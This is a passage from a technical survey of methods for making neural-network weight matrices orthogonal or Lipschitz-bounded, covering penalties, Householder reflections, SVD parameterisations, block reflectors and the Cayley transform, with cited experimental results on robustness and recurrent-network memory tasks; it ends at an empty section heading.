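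Residual networks add the output of a block of layers to its input, which can raise the Lipschitz constant to 2. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, whose constant is at most 1.

They tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent for perturbations with about 1% and 2.2% of the length of the image:

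| | CIFAR-10, clean | 1% | 2.2% | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Orthogonality and averaging | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary, trained on adversarial examples | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |

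The full method beat the ordinary network in every column, but training an ordinary network on adversarial examples made it more robust than the full method did. A network with orthogonality but no averaging did worse than the unconstrained network against the larger perturbation. The attack is weak by later standards because it takes only one step. Cisse and colleagues reported no certified radii, and they applied only weight decay to the last layer, so the network as a whole had no fixed Lipschitz bound.

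With c = 0.0003, each step removes about 0.06% of the remaining error in a singular value near 1. Halving the error takes about 1,155 steps, or three passes through the CIFAR training images, if nothing counteracts the pull towards orthogonality. Cisse and colleagues found that the singular values of their trained fully connected network were tightly concentrated around 1. Anil and colleagues warn that the weights can end up far from orthogonal when the training gradients are large compared with this pull, particularly if training stops early. They saw this on handwritten digits, though the penalty still had a useful regularising effect.

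### From a measured residual to a guarantee

A penalty does not guarantee orthogonal weights, because the rest of the loss also affects them. Suppose the data loss would fall by 0.1 for each unit increase in a singular value s. Training then settles where the penalty's derivative with respect to s, 2bs(s² − 1), equals 0.1. This gives s ≈ 1.02 for b = 1, but s ≈ 1.90 for b = 0.01.

This problem also arises in practice. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) applies such penalties to a matrix that maps between two models' representations. With penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01, the results were comparable to those with no orthogonality constraint. The paper instead proposes a penalty with an explicit tolerance for ‖WᵀW − I‖_F. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, object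 more generally that regularisation gives no theoretical bound on a trained network's sensitivity.

The reply is that the finished weights can be measured. Let d be the spectral norm of the residual WᵀW − I. For a square or tall matrix, the eigenvalues of the residual are the numbers s² − 1, one for each singular value s. None of them exceeds d, so

‖W‖ ≤ √(1 + d).

If d is below 1, every singular value is also at least √(1 − d). For a wide matrix, the same argument works with WWᵀ − I.

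With d = 0.1, each layer has a norm of at most √1.1, or about 1.049. The product bound over 20 layers is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This bound is guaranteed, but for the same margin it gives certified radii about 2.6 times smaller than a bound of 1 would.

The calculation requires an upper bound on d, but power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below. The Frobenius norm of the residual is a safe substitute because it is never smaller than the spectral norm, and it takes one pass to compute, but it can be much larger. If a matrix has 512 singular values and each s² is 1.01, the spectral residual is 0.01 and the Frobenius residual is 0.226. The resulting upper bounds on ‖W‖ are 1.005 and 1.107.

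A final rescaling that divides each of the 20 matrices by √1.1 brings every norm to at most 1 and so restores a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the network. In a ReLU network, if the bias of layer k is also divided by 1.1^(k/2), all scores shrink by a factor of 2.6 and the predictions don't change. The margins shrink by the same factor as the Lipschitz bound, so the certified radii don't change either. Rescaling therefore helps only when another part of the system requires a 1-Lipschitz network.

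### Variants of the penalty

Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, compared four penalties. One is based on *mutual coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns of a matrix, and penalises the largest entry of WᵀW − I. Another is based on the *restricted isometry property* from the theory of sparse signals, which requires a matrix to nearly preserve the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. Bansal and colleagues extended this requirement to all vectors, which turns it into a penalty on the spectral norm of WᵀW − I. They estimate this norm with two rounds of power iteration.

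These are their test errors, in percent, for a 28-layer wide residual network:

| Penalty | Quantity penalised | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.16 | 20.50 |
| Soft orthogonality | ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² | 3.76 | 18.56 |
| Double soft orthogonality | ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² + ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F² | 3.86 | 18.21 |
| Mutual coherence | largest entry of WᵀW − I | 3.68 | 18.90 |
| Spectral restricted isometry | spectral norm of WᵀW − I | 3.60 | 18.19 |

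The spectral version had the lowest error in five of the six tested combinations of network and dataset. It also directly penalises the residual d used in a Lipschitz bound. Mutual coherence controls d poorly, because small entries can add up. If 512 unit-length columns have pairwise inner products of 0.01, the largest entry of the residual is 0.01, but d is 5.11 and the matrix has norm 2.47.

When W is wide, WᵀW has some eigenvalues equal to 0, so the residual WᵀW − I has eigenvalues of −1 and its spectral norm can't fall below 1. If computed exactly, the spectral penalty would therefore be constant and have zero gradient until some singular value of W exceeded √2. Using WWᵀ for wide matrices avoids this.

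Bansal and colleagues also regard soft orthogonality as flawed for wide matrices, since WᵀW can't get close to the identity, and they introduced the double version to fix this. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an older lemma that ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F² differ only by a constant. The two terms therefore have the same gradient, and the double penalty is equivalent to the single one with its coefficient doubled. On a third network, the double penalty had an error of 19.78% on CIFAR-100, against 17.59% for the single one. This gap has to come from the coefficient or from chance, not from the extra term enforcing a less useful kind of orthogonality, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. The smaller differences in the table therefore deserve some caution.

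These experiments measured accuracy and give little information about Lipschitz bounds. Bansal and colleagues reduced the penalty in stages and switched it off after 120 passes through the data, because they suspected that orthogonality is too strict late in training. After that, the weights were free to drift away from orthogonality. Without this schedule, the errors with the spectral version rose to 3.93% and 19.09%. Yoshida and Miyato's plain penalty on ‖W‖ gave 3.93% and 19.08% on the same network, so the spectral version's advantage over it seems to depend entirely on the schedule.

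The plain Frobenius penalty is still in use. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) applies it to networks that learn a series of tasks, where growing and increasingly uneven singular values can gradually block gradients. According to the paper, the penalty counters this growth but can't ensure good gradients if the activations saturate or switch off.

### Penalties for convolutions

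Applying the penalty to the reshaped kernel R doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel with every weight equal to 1/3 has a penalty of zero, but its layer multiplies the pixel values of a uniform image by 3.

Wang and colleagues penalise the layer's full matrix, in which each row is a filter placed at one position in the image. Rows whose patches don't overlap are perpendicular, so only overlapping positions need checking. Convolving the kernel with itself gives all the inner products for these positions. The result should be 1 for a filter matched with itself at the same position and 0 everywhere else. The uniform kernel doesn't meet this condition, because its inner product with a copy shifted by one pixel is 2/3. The penalty L is the sum of the squared errors in this self-convolution, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the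 image size.

On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network had an accuracy of 75.3% with no penalty, 76.5% with the penalty on R and 78.1% with the penalty on L. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the penalty on L reduced the error of a 34-layer network from 26.70% to 25.87%, compared with 26.10% for spectral restricted isometry. It made training 9% slower.

An orthogonal convolution doesn't always exist. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, determine when one does for images that wrap around at the edges. They consider a layer with C input channels, M output channels and a k × k kernel that moves S pixels at a time.

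- If M ≤ CS², an orthogonal layer exists exactly when M ≤ Ck².
- If M ≥ CS², one exists exactly when S ≤ k.

Any layer with S ≤ k meets these conditions, and nearly all practical designs have S ≤ k. The main exception is a shortcut in standard residual networks that uses a 1 × 1 kernel with a stride of 2 and doubles the number of channels from C to 2C. Each output pixel has 2C values that depend on only C inputs, so the rows can't all be perpendicular.

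Zero padding is far more restrictive. An output at the corner of the image uses only part of the kernel, and an output in the middle uses all of it, yet the matrix rows for both must have length 1. The weights that the corner output doesn't use must therefore be zero. Repeating the argument for the opposite corner leaves only the central weight, so the layer can mix channels but not neighbouring pixels. Achour and colleagues note that approximately orthogonal layers may still be expressive with zero padding, which favours a penalty over an exact constraint.

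They also prove how the size of L relates to the true deviation, again with wrap-around. For an N × N output, the squared Frobenius residual of the whole layer is N²L, which grows with the image. The spectral residual d doesn't grow in this way. It is at most √(αL), where for M ≤ CS²

α = (2⌊(k − 1)/S⌋ + 1)² M

and ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. With 128 channels in and out, k = 3 and S = 2, √α is about 34. If training reaches L = 10⁻⁶, then d ≤ 0.034 and the layer's norm is at most 1.017, for images of any size large enough to hold the overlapping kernels. Twenty such layers have a product bound of about 1.4. At L = 0.01, the same formula allows a norm of 2.1 per layer, so the penalty has to get very small before the guarantee is worth much.

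Minimising L alone often makes a layer orthogonal, but it usually fails when M = CS², which includes the many layers that keep the same number of channels and have a stride of 1. Achour and colleagues tested 44,924 layer designs. The result was almost perfectly orthogonal whenever M differed from CS², but only 14% of runs succeeded when they were equal. Most singular values were close to 1 even in the failed runs. That may be good enough for accuracy, but a Lipschitz bound depends on the largest singular value, so a few outliers can ruin it. In their later experiments, they avoided the problem by alternating between C and C + 2 channels.

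### What equal singular values can erase

Training can adjust the singular values of an ordinary weight matrix to enlarge directions that matter for the task and shrink those that carry noise. A square orthogonal matrix scales all directions equally, so it can't, for example, keep one coordinate unchanged and cut another to a tenth, even though that map is 1-Lipschitz. A product of several square orthogonal matrices has the same limitation because it is also orthogonal.

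Extra width can avoid this problem. A tall semi-orthogonal layer can map a coordinate x to the pair (0.1x, 0.995x), which has the same length as x, and a wide layer after it can discard the second entry, leaving 0.1x. This works if the activation between them leaves both values unchanged. The objection therefore matters most in narrow networks and in stacks of square layers.

For some tasks, requiring orthogonal weights doesn't reduce the set of functions a network can represent. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1 and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. No layer in such a network can lengthen the gradient, so if any layer shortened it, its final length would be less than 1. Directions with smaller singular values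 therefore have no effect on the output. *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* (Müller, Klein and Weinmann, 2019) relies on this result for image generators whose discriminator estimates a distance between real and generated images, because the ideal discriminator has a gradient of length 1, which an ordinary classifier doesn't need.

The evidence from classifiers is mixed. In the fully connected networks of Cisse and colleagues, ordinary training with weight decay left 99% of the variation in the fourth layer in 0.5% of its 2,048 dimensions, or about ten, the same as the number of classes. The Parseval network spread that variation over 56% of the dimensions and was more accurate. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Achour and colleagues found that enforcing orthogonality less strictly, by lowering the weight of their penalty from 10 to 0.01, clearly improved accuracy on clean images and made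 a ten-step attack hardly more effective.

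## Householder reflections and clamped singular values

A penalty makes a weight matrix only approximately orthogonal, so certifying a layer's Lipschitz bound requires measuring the deviation. A product of Householder reflections is exactly orthogonal, whatever values training gives its parameters. If a layer needs unequal singular values, its weight matrix can combine two such products, which determine the singular vectors, with a separate list of singular values clamped to a chosen interval.

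### One reflection, and two

Choose a nonzero vector u. Any vector x splits into a part along u, which is (uᵀx/‖u‖²)u, and a part perpendicular to u. A mirror perpendicular to u reverses the part along u and leaves the rest alone. Subtracting the part along u once would remove it, so subtracting it twice reverses it:

Hx = x − 2(uᵀx/‖u‖²)u, which means H = I − 2uuᵀ/‖u‖².

This matrix is the Householder reflection. It is symmetric, so HᵀH = H², and multiplying out gives

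H² = I − 4uuᵀ/‖u‖² + 4u(uᵀu)uᵀ/‖u‖⁴ = I,

because uᵀu = ‖u‖² and the last two terms cancel. So H is orthogonal. It has the eigenvalue −1 in the direction of u and 1 in the n − 1 perpendicular directions, which makes its determinant −1.

The program stores u and trains its entries freely, since every nonzero u gives an orthogonal matrix. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to Hx, then the gradient with respect to u is

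−(2/‖u‖²) [(uᵀx)g + (uᵀg)x − 2(uᵀx)(uᵀg)u/‖u‖²].

The gradient with respect to u is orthogonal to u because the length of u has no effect on H. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step therefore cannot shorten u, so u never reaches zero, where the formula for H is undefined. Adam and weight decay can shorten u, but they are very unlikely to make it exactly zero.

Two reflections make a rotation. In the plane, u = (1, 0) gives the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and u = (1, 1) gives the one with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Applying the reflection for (1, 0) and then the one for (1, 1) gives the product

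R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

R sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it rotates the plane anticlockwise by 90 degrees. A pair of reflections always rotates by twice the angle between their vectors, and that angle is 45 degrees here. Swapping the order of the reflections makes the rotation clockwise.

### How many reflections reach every orthogonal matrix

Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues used products of Householder reflections in recurrent networks in *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections* (2017). A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a list of n numbers, the hidden state. At each step it multiplies the state by the same n × n transition matrix W, adds a term for the new input and applies an activation. Because W acts hundreds of times, singular values even slightly away from 1 can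 make signals and gradients explode or vanish.

For any orthogonal matrix Q, n factors are enough. Its first column has length 1, and a mirror halfway between two vectors of equal length swaps them, so some reflection sends that column to (1, 0, …, 0). The other columns are perpendicular to it, so their first entries become 0. This leaves an orthogonal matrix of size n − 1, and the next reflection acts only on the last n − 1 coordinates. (If a column is already in place, any reflection that leaves it unchanged will do.) After n − 1 reflections, a single number is left, either 1 or −1. Each reflection is its own inverse, so Q is the product of these n − 1 reflections and the diagonal matrix diag(1, …, 1, ±1).

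A product of n ordinary Householder reflections always has determinant (−1)ⁿ, so it can't represent any orthogonal matrix with the opposite determinant. For example, diag(1, −1) has determinant −1 and can't be a product of exactly two reflections. The last reflection acts in one dimension, where the reflection formula gives 1 − 2u²/u² = −1 for every nonzero u. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore replace it with a number u₁ that may be 1 or −1.

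Training makes little use of this freedom. After each update, their program resets u₁ to −1 if it is zero or negative and to 1 otherwise. They trained with Adam at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. At the highest rate, an update typically moves u₁ from 1 to about 0.99, and the reset puts it back. u₁ almost certainly keeps its initial sign, so training reaches only half of the orthogonal matrices.

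If W is a product of only m < n reflections, it leaves every vector perpendicular to all m reflection vectors unchanged, so it acts as the identity on at least n − m dimensions. W therefore cannot be, for example, −I or a rotation that turns every vector by 90 degrees. This restriction may be harmless in a network that must retain information for hundreds of steps, because the network can store it in the directions that W leaves unchanged. Mhammedi and colleagues used 32 reflections for 256 hidden units in their best network for reading images pixel by pixel, so W left at least 224 dimensions unchanged.

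### Computing the product

Applying one reflection takes an inner product and a vector subtraction, about 4n arithmetic operations, without forming H. Multiplying by an ordinary n × n matrix takes about 2n². If we account for the zeros in the shorter vectors, m reflections take (4n − m + 2)m operations. For n = 256 and m = 32, this is about 31,800, about a quarter of the 130,800 for an ordinary matrix.

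With the full set of n reflections, a forward and a backward pass together take about 8n² operations per time step, compared with 5n² for an ordinary recurrent network. The 8n² figure assumes the program stores the result of every reflection at every time step, which multiplies the memory for hidden states by about n. Recomputing the results instead raises the total to about 11n².

Other exact constructions typically compute an orthogonal matrix once per update, using on the order of n³ operations. Reflections therefore reduce computation most when the program updates the weights after every sequence. Mhammedi and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage disappears when the number of sequences in a batch times their length is much larger than n.

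Operation counts are also a poor guide to speed on a graphics processor. Each reflection depends on the result of the one before, so the processor must compute n small inner products in sequence. Mathiasen, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *What if Neural Networks had SVDs?*, give the example of a processor with 4,000 cores working on vectors with 100 entries, which leaves 3,900 cores idle.

Their algorithm, FastH, groups the reflections, using a result from 1987. Suppose a product P of several reflections has the form I − 2ABᵀ. Multiplying it by one more reflection H, with a vector u of length 1, gives

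PH = P − 2(Pu)uᵀ = I − 2[A, Pu][B, u]ᵀ,

where [A, Pu] is the matrix A with Pu added as an extra column. So k reflections always fit into two n × k matrices. FastH splits the n reflections into groups of k, builds all the groups in parallel, and then applies them one after another with ordinary matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well. The number of sequential steps falls from about n to about n/k + k. For n = 768 and k = 32, that is 24 + 32 = 56.

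FastH gives the same output as the sequential method, apart from rounding. Mathiasen and colleagues measured it running up to 27 times as fast as the sequential method and up to 6 times as fast as an earlier parallel one. Earlier work often used few reflections just to save time, so some of its restrictions on the matrices came from a hardware problem that FastH largely removes.

### Holding the singular values in an interval

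An orthogonal matrix can't shrink one direction more than another. Zhang, Lei and Dhillon (2018), in *Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks via Efficient SVD Parameterization*, remove this limitation by storing the weight matrix as

W = USVᵀ,

where U and V are products of reflections and S is diagonal. This is the form of a singular value decomposition, but the program never has to compute one, because it trains the three factors directly. If the entries of S are nonnegative, they are the singular values of W.

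To control them, Zhang and colleagues give each entry a free parameter pᵢ and set

sᵢ = s* + 2r(sigmoid(pᵢ) − ½), with sigmoid(p) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ).

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so sᵢ lies between s* − r and s* + r for every pᵢ. Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues gave this formula in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017). They used s* = 1 and called r the margin, which is unrelated to a classifier's margin. They kept U and V orthogonal through the optimiser's update rather than through reflections.

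For a contractive layer, choose an upper limit c < 1 and a lower limit a ≥ 0, and set

s* = (c + a)/2 and r = (c − a)/2.

With c = 0.95 and a = 0.45, this gives s* = 0.7 and r = 0.25. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most 0.95 for any parameter values, provided the activation doesn't stretch distances. Setting c = 1 would keep every singular value below 1 in exact arithmetic, but the largest could be arbitrarily close to 1, so no rate of contraction would be known in advance.

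The plane example shows how the pieces fit together. Take U = R, the quarter turn built above, V = I and S = diag(0.9, 0.5). With s* = 0.7 and r = 0.25, these two values correspond to p = 2.197 and p = −2.197. The product is

W, with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.9, 0).

The matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.9) and (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0) turns every vector along an axis by 90 degrees and shrinks it. Its spectral norm is 0.9, so it is contractive. Applying it twice gives −0.45I, which shrinks every vector to 45% of its length, whereas the upper bound from the spectral norm alone is 81%. The actual figure is lower because the first step turns the direction that shrinks least onto the one that shrinks most.

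Zhang and colleagues usually set s* = 1 and r much smaller than 1 to keep gradients from vanishing over long sequences. These settings don't guarantee that the layers are contractive. With r = 0.01, a difference in the hidden state could grow by a factor of about 2,400 over 784 steps. A contractive transition matrix, on the other hand, makes the network forget earlier inputs. If each step multiplies a difference by at most 0.95, no more than 0.6% of it remains after 100 steps.

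With n factors on each side, the formula can represent every n × n matrix whose singular values lie strictly within the limits on S, or every n × n matrix if S has no limits. To cover both signs of the determinant, Zhang and colleagues let a zero vector stand for the identity instead of a reflection. Training is as unlikely to reach a zero vector as it is to flip the sign of u₁, so in practice the determinant again keeps its initial sign if S stays positive. They also prove that an m × n matrix needs only 2 min(m, n) reflections.

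The sigmoid slows training near either limit of the interval, because the derivative of sᵢ with respect to pᵢ is 2r·sigmoid(pᵢ)(1 − sigmoid(pᵢ)). In the plane example, the derivative is 0.125 at the middle of the interval and 0.045 where the sigmoid equals 0.9. It is also proportional to r, so a narrow interval slows learning everywhere. Vorontsov and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the learning rate of the pᵢ.

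### When U and V are only nearly orthogonal

*Constrained Block Nonlinear Neural Dynamical Models* (Skomski, Vasisht and colleagues, 2021) describes both the version with reflections and a softer one. The soft version stores U and V as ordinary, initially orthogonal matrices and adds penalties on UUᵀ − I, UᵀU − I and the same expressions for V. A sigmoid still confines the entries of S. The paper models physical systems such as a chemical reactor and a pair of connected water tanks.

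This is simpler to program, but the entries of S are the singular values of W only if U and V are exactly orthogonal. Let d_U and d_V be the spectral norms of UᵀU − I and VᵀV − I. The bound from the previous section applies to each factor, so if the entries of S lie between 0 and c,

‖W‖ ≤ c√((1 + d_U)(1 + d_V)).

With c = 0.95 and both residuals at 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.045, so contraction is no longer guaranteed. The residuals must be below about 0.05 to restore the guarantee, and the training procedure does not ensure this. The lower limit on the singular values fails in the same way.

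This matters for models that feed their output back in. Skomski and colleagues run theirs for thousands of steps from a single starting state. A factor of 1.045 per step would allow a difference between two states to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ in a thousand steps, although the actual growth may be far smaller. Measuring the residuals after training gives a valid bound, but reflections don't need this extra step because they meet the limit c by construction.

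### Strict orthogonality and slack in recurrent networks

The experiments with these methods mostly test memory. In the *addition task*, a network reads a long list of random numbers and has to output the sum of the two that are marked. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. In the *copying task*, it reads ten symbols followed by a long stretch of blanks, and then has to repeat the symbols. In *pixel MNIST*, it reads an image of a handwritten digit as 784 separate pixels and has to identify the digit. A harder version scrambles the pixels with one fixed permutation.

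Orthogonality clearly helped with the addition task. Mhammedi and colleagues trained an orthogonal network with 128 hidden units and 16 reflections on sequences of 400 and 800 numbers. Its error fell below 0.167 within 5,000 iterations at both lengths. A plain recurrent network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores), each with about the same number of parameters, did not get below that error. Zhang and colleagues found that every network they tried learned the task with 30 numbers, but with 300, only the orthogonal network and their own network with singular values near 1 learned it in reasonable time.

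On pixel MNIST, the differences are smaller:

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values near 1, 16 + 16 reflections (Zhang and colleagues) | 128 | 6,000 | 97.7% |
| Orthogonal, 32 reflections (Mhammedi and colleagues) | 256 | 11,000 | 97.2% |
| Unitary, restricted set of matrices | 512 | 16,000 | 97.5% |
| Unitary, all matrices allowed | 116 | 16,000 | 92.8% |
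| LSTM | 128 | 64,000 | 97.3% |

Unitary matrices are the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones. Mhammedi and colleagues show that a unitary network with n hidden units is equivalent to an orthogonal one with 2n, which stores the real and imaginary parts separately. The two unitary rows suggest that, for a fixed number of parameters, a large hidden state with a restricted matrix can be much better than a small one with a general matrix, which supports using few reflections. Zhang and colleagues' network beats the strictly orthogonal one by half a point, but this is weak evidence that slack in the singular values helps, because they report the best result from a search over training settings.

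Vorontsov and colleagues tested slack directly by varying the margin r around 1. The table gives accuracy on the two MNIST tasks, where higher is better. It also gives bits per character for predicting the next character of English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, where lower is better:

| Margin | Pixel MNIST | Scrambled MNIST | Sentences up to 75 characters | Sentences up to 300 characters |
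|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal) | 77.18% | 83.56% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 85.47% | 89.63% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 94.10% | 91.44% | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 93.84% | 90.83% | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| No limit | 93.24% | 90.51% | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| LSTM | 97.30% | 92.62% | 1.92 | 1.64 |

All the networks, including the LSTM, started with orthogonal transition matrices. On both MNIST tasks, a margin of 0.1 did best and strict orthogonality did worst. On text, allowing a margin helped with short sentences but hurt once the data included long ones. Vorontsov and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict at every step first learns very local patterns, and that a tight margin can push it to learn longer ones.

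The poor MNIST results at margin 0 seem to come mostly from the tanh activation. An orthogonal matrix preserves the signal's length, but tanh shrinks it a little at every step. When the margin allowed it, the average singular value rose to about 1.05, which would partly offset the shrinkage. Multiplying the input to tanh by 1.05 brought the strictly orthogonal network close to the best result. With OPLU, an activation that preserves length because it only sorts pairs of numbers, the networks did equally well at every margin, scoring over 90% on the scrambled task.

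The orthogonal network of Mhammedi and colleagues also reached 97.2% on pixel MNIST, 20 points more than the orthogonal network in this table. It had twice as many hidden units and used an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training also differed. Vorontsov and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for U and V, compared with 10⁻⁴ for the other parameters, and at margin 0 the transition matrix can change only through U and V. These rates are hard to compare because the optimisers differ, but the table probably overstates how much orthogonality itself hurts performance. The same is true for text, where an orthogonal network from Mhammedi and colleagues reached 1.68 bits per character, matching an LSTM with about as many parameters.

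The copying task shows most clearly how much margin is useful. Vorontsov and colleagues removed the activation from the hidden state for this task. With waits of 200 to 1,000 steps, wider margins made learning faster. With 10,000 steps, margins above 0.001 made it slower, and the network with no limit never learned the task. This is consistent with how much growth each margin allows over 10,000 steps, which is a factor of up to 22,000 for a margin of 0.001 and about 10⁴³ for a margin of 0.01. The useful margin therefore shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

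The result also depended on the activation. With waits of 1,000 steps and a margin of 0.3, the network failed when the activation multiplied negative numbers by 0.5 or 0.7, and succeeded only when the activation left them unchanged. Mhammedi and colleagues had similar trouble with an activation that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, and using OPLU instead fixed the problem.

Too small a margin can also keep training from getting started. On addition with 1,000 numbers, Vorontsov and colleagues found that the error did not fall below 0.167 in 2,000 epochs with a margin of 0 or with no limit, while margins of 1, 10 and 100 worked. These margins are too loose to provide a useful Lipschitz bound, since a margin of 10 lets a singular value reach 11.

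Zhang and colleagues also tested feedforward networks with 128-unit layers on MNIST. Plain networks failed beyond 35 layers and residual networks beyond 70, but both kept working at greater depths when their weights had the form USVᵀ.

### Block reflectors

A single formula can also reflect several directions at once. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use it in BRONet, an image classifier with certified robustness. The free parameter is now a tall n × q matrix V with independent columns, and the weight matrix is

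W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V has one column u, then VᵀV is the number ‖u‖² and W is the Householder reflection. In general, P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the projection onto the space that the columns of V span. It is symmetric and satisfies P² = P, so

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

W reverses every vector in that space and leaves every vector perpendicular to it unchanged, so it has eigenvalue −1 with multiplicity q and eigenvalue 1 with multiplicity n − q.

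A block reflector with q columns generally differs from a product of q arbitrary reflections, though the two agree when the columns are perpendicular. Mhammedi and colleagues write the product as I − UT⁻¹Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the reflection vectors and T is the part of UᵀU above the diagonal plus half its diagonal. The block reflector uses half of the whole matrix VᵀV in place of T. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the product of reflections is a quarter turn, while the block reflector is −I, a half turn.

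A block reflector is always symmetric, so no single one can be a quarter turn. Lai and colleagues accept this restriction and rely on several layers together to produce the maps that one layer can't. In return, they get an exact formula that requires inverting only a q × q matrix, with no iteration that might stop too early.

The rank q controls how much W can vary. At q = n, V is square and W is −I for every V, so training cannot change the layer. For smaller q, W depends only on the space that the columns of V span, and choosing a q-dimensional space in n dimensions takes q(n − q) independent numbers. This count is largest at q = n/2. For n = 512, the maximum is 65,536, about half of the 130,816 needed to describe an arbitrary orthogonal matrix of that size. Ranks of n/4 and 3n/4 give equal freedom, because replacing the space with its orthogonal complement only changes the sign of W.

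Lai and colleagues tested four ranks on CIFAR-100 in a network of width 512. Certified accuracy is at perturbation sizes of 36/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14 and 0.42:

| Rank q | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/8 | 52.8% | 40.2% | 20.3% | 1.57 |
| n/4 | 54.0% | 40.2% | 19.3% | 1.92 |
| n/2 | 54.1% | 39.7% | 18.6% | 2.82 |
| 3n/4 | 53.5% | 39.8% | 18.9% | 3.75 |

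A rank of n/2, which Lai and colleagues call the best choice, had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest certified accuracy at both sizes. A rank of n/8 had the highest certified accuracy, or tied for it, in little more than half the time. A rank of 3n/4 took about twice as long as n/4 and was slightly less accurate on all three measures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they used n/8 to reduce overfitting.

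For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform, with complex matrices and the conjugate transpose in place of Vᵀ. The result is a real, orthogonal convolution if the image wraps around at the edges. To limit the effect of wrapping, the program first pads the image with zeros. In most of the networks, it then crops the output, which can shorten a vector slightly but never lengthen it, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 still holds.

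## Other ways to build and keep orthogonal matrices

A block reflector can produce only symmetric matrices, and a long product of Householder reflections runs inefficiently on graphics processors. Four other maps turn an unconstrained n × n matrix M directly into an orthogonal matrix W. Each can produce every rotation (an orthogonal matrix with determinant 1) or nearly every one, and takes on the order of n³ operations. The alternative is to train W itself, with an optimiser that keeps it orthogonal at every step.

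### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both turn a skew-symmetric matrix A, one where Aᵀ = −A, into an orthogonal matrix. Any square matrix M gives a skew-symmetric one through A = M − Mᵀ. The diagonal of A is zero and each entry below it is the negative of its mirror entry above, so an n × n skew-symmetric matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, the same number needed to describe an n × n orthogonal matrix.

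The Cayley transform is

W = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹.

The matrix I − A/2 is always invertible. Since Aᵀ = −A, the number xᵀAx equals its own negative, so it is zero. If (I − A/2)x = 0, multiplying on the left by xᵀ then gives ‖x‖² = 0, so x = 0. The same sign change gives Wᵀ = (I + A/2)⁻¹(I − A/2). The four factors in WᵀW commute because they depend only on A, so they cancel in pairs and WᵀW = I.

No choice of A gives W an eigenvalue of −1. Suppose Wx = −x and let y = (I − A/2)⁻¹x. Then (I + A/2)y = −(I − A/2)y, which simplifies to 2y = 0, so y and x are both zero. This rules out every orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, because such a matrix always has −1 as an eigenvalue. It also rules out some rotations, such as the half turn of the plane.

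Few rotations have an eigenvalue of exactly −1, but eigenvalues close to −1 also cause problems. In the plane, the matrix A with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) gives a rotation by 2 arctan(a/2). A quarter turn needs a = 2, while 179 degrees needs a = 229. At 179 degrees, a small change in a changes the angle about 13,000 times less than it would at a = 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. This can easily happen with large matrices. A random 512 × 512 rotation turns 256 perpendicular planes by angles spread fairly evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so at least one angle is usually within about a degree of 180.

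Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, point out that the entries of A tend to infinity if the best W has an eigenvalue of −1. Helfrich and colleagues had multiplied W by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. This can make matrices with determinant −1 representable, but other matrices then become impossible to represent.

The matrix inversion takes the most computation, and *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2025), a paper on a software library of Lipschitz layers, describes it as a possible bottleneck.

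### The matrix exponential

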